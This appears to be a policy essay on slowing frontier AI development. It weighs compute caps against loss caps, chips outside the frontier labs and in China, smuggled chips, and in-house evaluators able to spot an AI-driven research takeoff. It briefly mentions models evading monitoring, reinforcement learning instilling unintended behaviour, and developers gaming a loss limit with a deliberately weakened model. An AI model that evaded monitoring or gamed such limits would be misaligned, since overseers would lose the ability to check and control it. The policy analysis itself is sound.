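Unlike a limit on loss, a limit on training compute becomes easier to satisfy as algorithms improve, because each year the same number of operations produces a better model. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 would already have fallen below a threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

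On 4 December, Kaplan welcomed the proposed limit on loss but objected that loss does not account for reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 on a combined measure of capability, against 149 for o3, according to his figures as summarised by the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技 in *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026). A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 first. Kaplan fears that such a limit would lead developers to put more into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to teach models unintended behaviour. Developers could also use the delay to find better training methods, a point Lorica (2026) highlights in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*.

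Developers could also make the loss look worse without making the model weaker. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give the example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would predict ordinary text badly and so appear to comply with the limit. They still think the proposal would be good, but less good than others. Kaplan also wants developers to track how capable the finished model is, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

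### Compute outside the frontier developers

Amodei's proposed law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Most chips in operation serve other companies. If a cap limited the leaders to 15% of their compute, a company outside the law's scope could in principle rent more chips for research than any of the leaders could use.

For a few months this may not matter much. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that most major advances in AI, including modern language models and reasoning models, have come from the organisations with the most compute. Companies with less compute tend to do better by copying. If the leaders slow down, there will be less to copy, and if they keep their methods and best models private, the others will also need time to catch up. A rule could close some of the gap by covering any company with research compute above a certain level, even if it has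 no frontier model.

China is a harder problem. Amodei says the American lead is rarely more than six to twelve months. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) argues that Chinese companies can catch up quickly even when American developers pull ahead. If American developers waited 60 to 90 days each generation and China didn't slow down at all, a lead of six to twelve months would be gone in two to six generations. China would probably slow somewhat, because part of its progress comes from learning from American models.

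In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China were determined to race, American developers would resume research as slowly as they could without losing the race.

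Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted an agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research. People could still use today's safer AI. The two governments don't trust each other, so the draft relies heavily on verification. For chips already installed, that means either monitoring them where they are or moving them to sites that both sides can inspect.

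Pooling the chips at a few sites would make them easier to watch, because inspectors could count them and control their network connections. But it would disrupt the businesses that use them, and a host country could seize its site if the agreement broke down. Monitoring chips in place costs less but needs access to far more buildings. Either way, the agreement would bring compute held outside the frontier developers under the same rules.

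### Undeclared chips

Inspectors can only monitor chips they know about. Smuggling networks have brought banned Nvidia chips into China, and the chips' owners would be unlikely to declare them.

Large sites are hard to hide because they need so much electricity. But 10,000 H100e need only about 11 megawatts, which an ordinary industrial building could use. At 30% of peak performance, they could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about six and a half months. A hidden site of that size could hardly affect a three-month takeoff, but it could matter during a pause lasting years, especially as algorithms improved.

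The owner might be able to use chips spread across several sites. Moonshot reportedly trained Kimi K3 by joining eight-chip Blackwell servers across several data centres, according to *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* in Tom's Hardware. Inspectors who looked only for buildings full of chips could miss servers spread out this way. Network traffic between the sites might reveal them, but only if someone was already monitoring it.

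Registering chips when companies sell them is much easier than finding them later, and fast growth means a new register would soon cover most computing power. If the installed base keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, a register of chips entering use from January 2027 would cover 62% of the world's computing power after one year and 85% after two. The location checks in the Chip Security Act could be a starting point for such a register. Waiting until a takeoff begins would leave only a few months to track down the whole installed base.

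### Powers and monitors needed before a takeoff

A government might not notice a takeoff in time. In *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 workshop, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) warn that AI research could speed up enormously inside companies, with few visible effects until the resulting systems operated outside them. Developers often use new models internally before releasing them. Almost all public evidence on this comes from what companies choose to publish, and the first transparency laws for frontier AI don't focus on automated research.

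Evaluators sent in after a three-month takeoff had begun could spend much of it agreeing on access and learning how the company works. Evaluators already working inside the company could report changes within days. Amodei proposes such evaluators, modelled on bank supervisors. He also proposes tests, run by the government or licensed outsiders, that could block a model's training as well as its release.

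Evaluators also need somewhere to send their findings. When METR assessed Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted most of the strongest evidence to avoid helping other developers. A regulator that could read such evidence in confidence would avoid this problem, but it would need the legal right to demand the evidence and staff who could understand it.

Even complete access might not produce a clear warning. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure what to make of it. If a law let officials cap research compute only after proving that a takeoff had begun, the cap could come too late. A wait between generations or a permanent cap on research compute requires no such proof, but it slows AI development, including useful work, even if no takeoff ever comes.
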